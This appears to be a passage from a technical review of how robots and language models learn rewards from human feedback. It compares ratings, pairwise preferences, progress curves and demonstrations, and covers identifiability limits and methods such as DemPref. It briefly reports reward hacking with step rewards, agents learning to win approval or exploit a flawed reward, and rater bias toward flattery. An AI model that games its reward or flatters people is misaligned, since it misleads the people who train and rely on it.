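In their survey, Zhang and colleagues separate how accurately a model estimates progress from how well it works as a reward. An accurate estimator can still make a poor reward, since it may be too noisy or too slow for a robot that needs a reward at every step. A reward may also improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and a higher success rate may be due as much to how the robot explores or how people reset the scene as to the reward.

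A model's progress estimates can be unfaithful in several ways. It may put the frames of a successful video in order without correctly estimating how much of the task is done. It may produce a smooth, plausible curve that doesn't depend on the instruction. It may also give a confident number when the robot's arm hides the object and it should report that progress is unclear. Robometer's correlation with time tests only the order of frames, and its τ tests the order of attempts. Choosing recordings for imitation requires little more than the correct order of attempts, but shaping also requires accurate changes in estimated progress within each attempt.

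People are still involved in the process. Zhang and colleagues list operators who steer robots through demonstrations, and annotators who score attempts, compare them, or mark key moments and stage boundaries. In many systems, people mark only a few of these points and a program fills in the labels between them. In others, a model proposes labels and people check them, though spot checks can miss an error that the model makes consistently.

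Careful labelling can still take a lot of work. For Event2Reward, people inspected about 100,000 recordings and annotated the 72,592 usable ones without seeing the labels that a language model had proposed. In one collection of 8,146 attempts, the person's label for the main type of event matched the language model's in 88% of cases. Independent reviewers settled 1,370 doubtful cases in that collection, choosing the person's label in 1,079 and the language model's in 230. Once the general model exists, a new task needs much less labelling, and marking events in five imperfect attempts took about a minute.

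### Step labels for language-model reasoning

A similar question in training language models to solve mathematics problems is how much each step contributed to the solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people mark about 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model trained on these marks chose a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained only on whether final answers were right. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with repeated trials, in which a language model completes the solution several times from a given step and a program counts how many completions reach the right answer. If three out of ten succeed before a step and seven out of ten after it, the step has raised the estimated chance of success by 0.4. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues used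 this gain as the reward for the step, and reinforcement learning needed five to six times fewer samples than with a reward model for final answers. But the developers of DeepSeek-R1 reported in 2025 that they had tried step rewards and gone back to rewarding mainly the final answer, partly because steps were hard to define and partly because of reward hacking. Repeated trials are also much harder with robots, which cannot easily return to an earlier physical state the way a program can restart a written solution from any line.

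## Scalar feedback, preferences and progress annotation compared

Suppose a robot has to stack a green block on a red one and makes three attempts, each with five moments. In attempt A, it reaches for the green block, grasps it, lifts it, carries it over the red one and sets it down. In attempt B, it reaches, grasps and lifts, then drops the block on the table and waits. In attempt C, it moves around above the table and never touches the block. A careful person might give these labels:

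| Feedback | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or criticism of each action | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1, −1, 0 | −1, 0, −1, 0, 0 |
| Rating of the attempt | Good | Neutral | Bad |
| Pairwise choices | Beats B and C | Beats C | Loses to both |
| Progress curve | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Scalar feedback and the progress curve both show when the drop happens in attempt B. The fourth action gets −1, and the curve falls from 0.6 to 0.1 at the same moment. If the person presses the key late, however, the −1 can be assigned to the waiting that follows.

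Neither the feedback totals nor the progress curves reliably rank the attempts. The feedback here adds up to +5 for attempt A, +2 for B and −2 for C, but a trainer who has already watched the robot succeed ten times may give no feedback during A. Its total of 0 would then put it below B. The curves show that only A succeeded, but whether B ends above C depends on how far the annotator lowers the curve after the drop.

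Ratings and choices rank the attempts but do not show where the drop occurred. If the person can only answer "good" or "bad", attempts B and C both get "bad", so the labels also do not distinguish the two failures.

A learner can try to infer from the order that the drop was bad, but three choices are not enough. Suppose the reward is 2 for setting the green block on the red one, 1 for dropping it and 0 for everything else. The attempts then total 2, 1 and 0, which agrees with every choice, but an agent trained on this reward might repeatedly pick up the block and drop it. A fourth attempt, in which the robot lifts the block and just holds it, would total 0. If the person prefers that attempt to B, which totals 1, the learner can discard the reward. Short clips expose the fault sooner, because people can compare the drop directly with the robot holding the block.

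The number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of attempts. For a robot that assists people with paralysis, *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) gives a maximum of 153 comparisons per situation, one for each pair among 18 options, whereas rating each option individually would take 18 ratings.

### The four signals side by side

| | Praise or criticism | Rating | Pairwise choice | Progress curve |
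|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | One recent action | One clip or attempt | Two clips or attempts | Every moment of one attempt |
| What the learner takes it to mean | A label to predict (TAMER), an advantage (COACH) or evidence that the action was right (SABL) | A return, or a band or rank of returns | Which clip has more reward or less regret | The order of moments, or the share of the task completed |
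| Does it depend on the current policy? | Yes in COACH, no in TAMER | Not in theory | Not in the usual models | No |
| Can one compare labels across attempts? | Poorly | Yes, until standards shift | Only where comparisons link the attempts | Reliably for success, loosely below it |
| Can one compare labels across people? | Poorly | Poorly | Fairly well | Order yes, height less so |
| Human time | A key press, but the trainer watches throughout | About 4 seconds for a short clip | About 3 to 7 seconds for two short clips | From under a second to about 2 seconds per frame |
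| Typical failure | The learner credits the wrong action, or praise keeps the agent circling | The agent learns to win approval | The reason for the choice stays hidden | The task has no single path, or the agent waits near the goal |

In practice, people's choices between clips can depend on the current policy. Dandekar and colleagues' participants chose the cautious drive more often after they had watched the simulated car crash. Neither the partial-return model nor the regret model includes this dependence, since the first uses a fixed reward and the second uses the best policy.

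Ratings are hard to compare because people's standards differ and shift, whereas with pairwise preferences people judge each clip against the other. But preferences only link the attempts that people compare. If one person compares Monday's attempts with each other and another person does the same for Tuesday's, none of their answers show which day's attempts were better, and the reward model has to estimate this from how similar the attempts look.

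The time per label depends heavily on the task. White and colleagues' participants took about 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 seconds per choice overall, but for the simulated cheetah a choice took more than twice as long as a rating because the two clips looked so alike. For progress curves, the low figure comes from Cabi and colleagues' robot videos and the high one from Rahtz and colleagues' blurry clips. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good-or-bad ratings take little time and effort, but that a system needs more of them because of their low resolution.

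### What unlimited data would settle

Unlimited feedback would remove some of these differences but not others. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions a learner still cannot tell apart when it has unlimited data and people behave exactly as it assumes.

Two kinds of change to a reward are especially hard to detect. One is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. The other moves reward between chance outcomes of the same action. Suppose that when the robot releases a block, the block stays on the stack half the time and falls off the other half. A reward of 1 for staying and 0 for falling averages 0.5, and swapping the two rewards gives the same average.

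| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who never errs | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
| Demonstrations with random errors, as Bayesian and maximum causal entropy IRL assume | Shaping, and moving reward between chance outcomes |
| The exact return of every whole attempt | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start |
| Choices between whole attempts, with Bradley-Terry errors | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
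| Choices between fragments of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | Nothing |
| Choices between fragments, without errors | The scale of the reward, and sometimes more |

The table leaves aside situations that never arise, where the reward can be anything.

People's errors are useful because, under the Bradley-Terry model, their frequency shows how much the returns of two clips differ. If someone picks the first clip in 73% of repeated trials, the returns differ by ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. Someone who never erred would pick the first clip every time, whether the difference was 1 or 100. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends on the precise form of the errors, so the "nothing" in the table reflects the assumed formula more than how people actually choose.

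Pairwise preferences can reveal a constant added to the reward at every step only if the clips being compared differ in length. Comparing two seconds of waiting with four, for example, would show whether waiting is penalised. Most systems show clips of equal length, so they cannot detect such a constant.

Even perfect judgements of whole attempts do not determine when in the attempt the robot earned its reward. Adding 1 to any stacking reward whenever the gripper lifts the block, and subtracting 1 whenever the block leaves the gripper, does not change the undiscounted totals of attempts A, B and C. Neither ratings of the attempts nor choices between them can therefore reveal the change. This is shaping with a potential of 1 while the gripper holds the block.

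If the agent stays in the same environment, most of this ambiguity is harmless, because nearly every kind of data in the table is enough to find an optimal policy. The exception is error-free choices when outcomes depend on chance, as in Knox and colleagues' gamble example.

The ambiguity matters more when the environment changes. If a new gripper makes the block stay on the stack 90% of the time, the true reward for a release averages 0.9 but the swapped reward averages 0.1, so an agent that learned the swapped reward would go back to the old gripper. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the data cannot rule out this kind of swap, the learned reward can take any average value wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. Their proof covers all data computable from action-values, including demonstrations with random errors. It should also cover praise that follows advantage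 and choices that follow regret, since both derive from action-values. Choices that follow partial return avoid the problem, because a person can watch the block stay in one clip and fall in the other.

These are limits for unlimited data. They do not show which kind of feedback gets closest with a hundred labels.

### What a progress curve adds and assumes

A progress curve shows how far along an attempt is at each moment. Using the curve as a potential supplies just the part of the reward that judgements of whole attempts don't determine. That part helped Nie and colleagues' robots learn faster.

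Progress annotation requires the annotator to assume that the task follows one path and that a single number can measure the distance along it. Suppose a robot puts down a green block so that it can straighten a crooked red one. One annotator may mark a drop in progress because the green block has left the gripper, while another may mark a rise because the robot has removed an obstacle. The number also doesn't measure how carefully the robot put the block down.

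### Tests with simulated labels

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, most of them walking or driving. A program that knew the true reward produced 10,000 labels of each kind:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- choices between two segments of up to 50 steps
- demonstrations by an expert policy
- corrections, in which an expert policy improved on a given segment
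- descriptions, which gave the average reward of a group of similar states and actions
- choices between two such groups.

They fitted a reward model to each kind and trained agents on it, with five data sets per task. Descriptions and choices between groups generally led to the best agents, though demonstrations did best for a simulated swimmer. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary choices between segments across the tasks. When the program added errors to its labels, reward models trained on ratings and choices drifted further from the true reward than those trained on descriptions.

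The success of descriptions is little evidence that they would work when people provide them. The program that gave the descriptions read off the true average reward for each of 10,000 groups of states, which no person could do. The study also gave every method the same number of labels, although demonstrating 50 steps takes far more effort than choosing between two clips.

A reward model's correlation with the true reward hardly predicted how well the agent performed. Models with a low correlation produced nearly expert agents for a simulated humanoid, while models with a high correlation produced poor agents for the four-legged Ant. Researchers who measure only a reward model's accuracy may therefore choose the wrong kind of feedback.

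Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of all six models. The average did as well as the best single kind of feedback for the cheetah, but no better than the typical single kind for a two-legged walker, so adding more kinds of feedback does not always help.

In White and colleagues' simulated tests, the number of rating levels affected how ratings compared with pairwise preferences. For a walking robot, ratings with five or six levels led to better results than preferences. For a four-legged robot, ratings with two or three levels beat preferences, but adding more levels made the results worse. White and colleagues suspect that the boundaries the program used between levels caused the decline.

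### Tests with people

Unlike a program, people don't always choose the clip with more reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, each with its true total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy. Kharyal and colleagues likewise found that people often gave different ratings to attempts with similar returns. They also cite a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms were tested with people other than their inventors.

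The existing tests with people are small, and most measure effort better than learning. The clearest result is that judging is easier than demonstrating. *Asking Smarter Questions* compares workload scores from 12 people who answered preference questions with scores from 12 others who had guided a robot arm by hand in an earlier study. Average physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations (p = 0.002). Overall workload was also lower for the questions, and there was no sign that they took more mental effort. Because the scores come from separate studies, the tasks and participants may also have differed.

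Correcting an agent seems to fall in between. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 11 people found correcting a policy less demanding than giving full demonstrations, on every measure except physical demand. Physical demand was unlikely to matter much because they were controlling simulated drones.

There is less evidence comparing ratings with choices. In White and colleagues' study, ratings did about as well as choices, or better. Some participants trained a one-legged robot to do a backflip, a task with no standard reward. Both kinds of feedback worked, and the researchers thought the best backflip from ratings was closer to what they wanted, though they judged this by eye from two selected videos.

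Which type of feedback works better can also depend on how evaluators judge the results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings of chatbot answers and another on rankings, and used each to pick the best of several answers. Each model's picks did better when evaluators gave the same type of feedback that the model was trained on. A study that uses rankings for both training and evaluation therefore gives rankings an advantage.

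None of these tests with people includes progress curves. The closest is Rahtz and colleagues' comparison of sketches with simple labels in the apple task.

### Feedback as a choice among options

One can sort kinds of feedback by their differences, as *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does along nine dimensions, or look for a formula that covers them all. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that a person who gives feedback is choosing from a set of options, even if nobody has listed the options. Each option stands for some behaviour of the robot, and the person tends to choose options that stand for behaviour with a high reward:

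P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))).

Here c is the option the person chose, ψ(c) is the behaviour it stands for, r is the total reward of that behaviour, and the sum runs over all the options c′. A large β means the person rarely errs. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model when the options are two clips, and a standard model of demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning when the options are all possible trajectories.

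| Feedback | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every attempt the person could have made | The attempt itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the arm | The robot's path, bent smoothly to include the push |
| Praise or criticism | "Good" or "bad" | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
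| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | The robot stopping there, or carrying on |

The entry for praise reflects the finding of MacGlashan and colleagues that people judge an action against what they expected from the learner.

The formula also shows why one demonstration is worth many comparisons. Suppose a candidate reward gives a successful attempt 3 and every other attempt 0, with β = 1. The probability that a person prefers the successful attempt to one other is 0.95 under the candidate reward and 0.5 under a constant reward, so this choice favours the candidate by a factor of 1.9. No single choice between two clips can favour it over the constant reward by a factor of more than 2. If the person instead demonstrates the successful attempt, out of 1,000 possible attempts, the probabilities are about 0.020 and 0.001, a factor of about 20.

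Because every kind of feedback gives a probability, a system can combine kinds by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations gave the most information at first, when the system knew little about the reward, and comparisons gave more later. Jeon and colleagues also suggest that a person's choice of feedback is informative, since someone who switches a robot off has decided that a small correction would not be enough.

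Their list does not include ten-point ratings or progress curves. A rating of 7 or a height of 0.6 on a progress curve does not stand for any particular behaviour, so applying the formula to either type of feedback requires an extra assumption.

### Objections to the choice model

The learner has to guess which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

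In tests on small simulated grids with a goal and patches of lava, a program gave one demonstration and the robot made a wrong assumption about what else the program could have shown. The mistake usually did no harm, and the median loss of reward was zero for every type. The worst losses came when the program lacked the best option and the robot also overlooked some of the options the program did have. The loss then averaged 2.1 and reached 24.7, while the average was at most 0.23 for the two most similar types of mistake.

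In one of these bad cases, the person had only two poor routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, so it inferred that the person wanted long routes and lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that the person had too many options rather than too few.

This objection affects demonstrations much more than comparisons, where the system chooses the two options. It still affects comparisons somewhat, since people may not see how two clips differ, as with OpenAI's robot hand.

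Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object to the exponential formula because it treats mistakes as random. They argue that feedback varies with the person and the situation, and that it changes as people learn about the system or get tired. Their position paper reports no experiments, but Yu and colleagues' raters did shift their standards, which supports the argument. More data averages out random errors but doesn't remove a bias that raters share, such as a liking for flattery. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

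The formula also leaves open whether people judge by reward or by regret, since Jeon and colleagues mention a version that uses action-values instead of rewards. This flexibility makes the formula convenient for combining signals, but it also makes the general claim that all feedback is some kind of choice hard to refute. Researchers can test a particular set of options and a particular measure of value, as Knox and colleagues did with the delivery van.

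### Demonstrations first, then preferences

Several methods use demonstrations and preferences together. Palan and colleagues introduced one called DemPref, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, developed it further. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer has chosen, and it works as follows:

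1. A person demonstrates the task, for instance by steering the robot by remote control.
2. The system computes a probability for every set of weights w, in proportion to exp(β w · Φ), where Φ is the total of each feature over the demonstrations. This is a form of Bayesian IRL.
3. It generates two new trajectories for which the person's answer should narrow down the weights the most.
4. The person chooses between them, and the system updates the probabilities. In Palan and colleagues' full version, the person ranks the two together with the original demonstration, and the best of the three stays for the next round.
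5. In Bıyık and colleagues' version, the questions stop when another answer would be worth less than the effort of giving it.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives the most information. The system can then choose its questions based on the demonstrations, whereas people do not tailor their demonstrations to reduce the system's uncertainty.

They also found that people may be unable to answer the question that would, in theory, be most informative. If a car might merge at any speed from 20 to 30 miles an hour, asking someone to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would cut the range in half, but nobody can tell the two apart. Their method therefore also accounts for how sure the person is likely to be of the answer.

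In simulations, DemPref needed significantly fewer questions than a method that learned from preferences alone. Palan and colleagues then had 15 people each spend about 30 minutes training a robot arm with seven joints on a reaching task. Participants preferred using DemPref to IRL and rated the robot as better at learning what they wanted with DemPref. This shows that adding preferences to demonstrations improves on demonstrations alone. Participants did not compare DemPref with the preference-only method, so the evidence that demonstrations reduce the number of questions comes only from the simulations.

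Ibarz and colleagues found a similar saving in human time in Atari games, but they used the demonstrations to train the initial policy by imitation rather than to infer a reward by IRL.

Skalse and colleagues' results suggest why the benefit takes this form. Two sources together can narrow down the reward more than either does alone only if each rules out rewards that the other allows, and within one environment most sources leave similar ambiguities. In theory, choices between fragments would determine the reward without any demonstrations. With a realistic number of questions, demonstrations help by indicating roughly what the person wants and by exposing the agent to behaviour it might never find by itself. DemPref still uses IRL as its first step. The Atari experiments and Robometer still use demonstrations, as examples to imitate or as a source of progress labels, but they infer the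 reward from people's or programs' judgements rather than through IRL.
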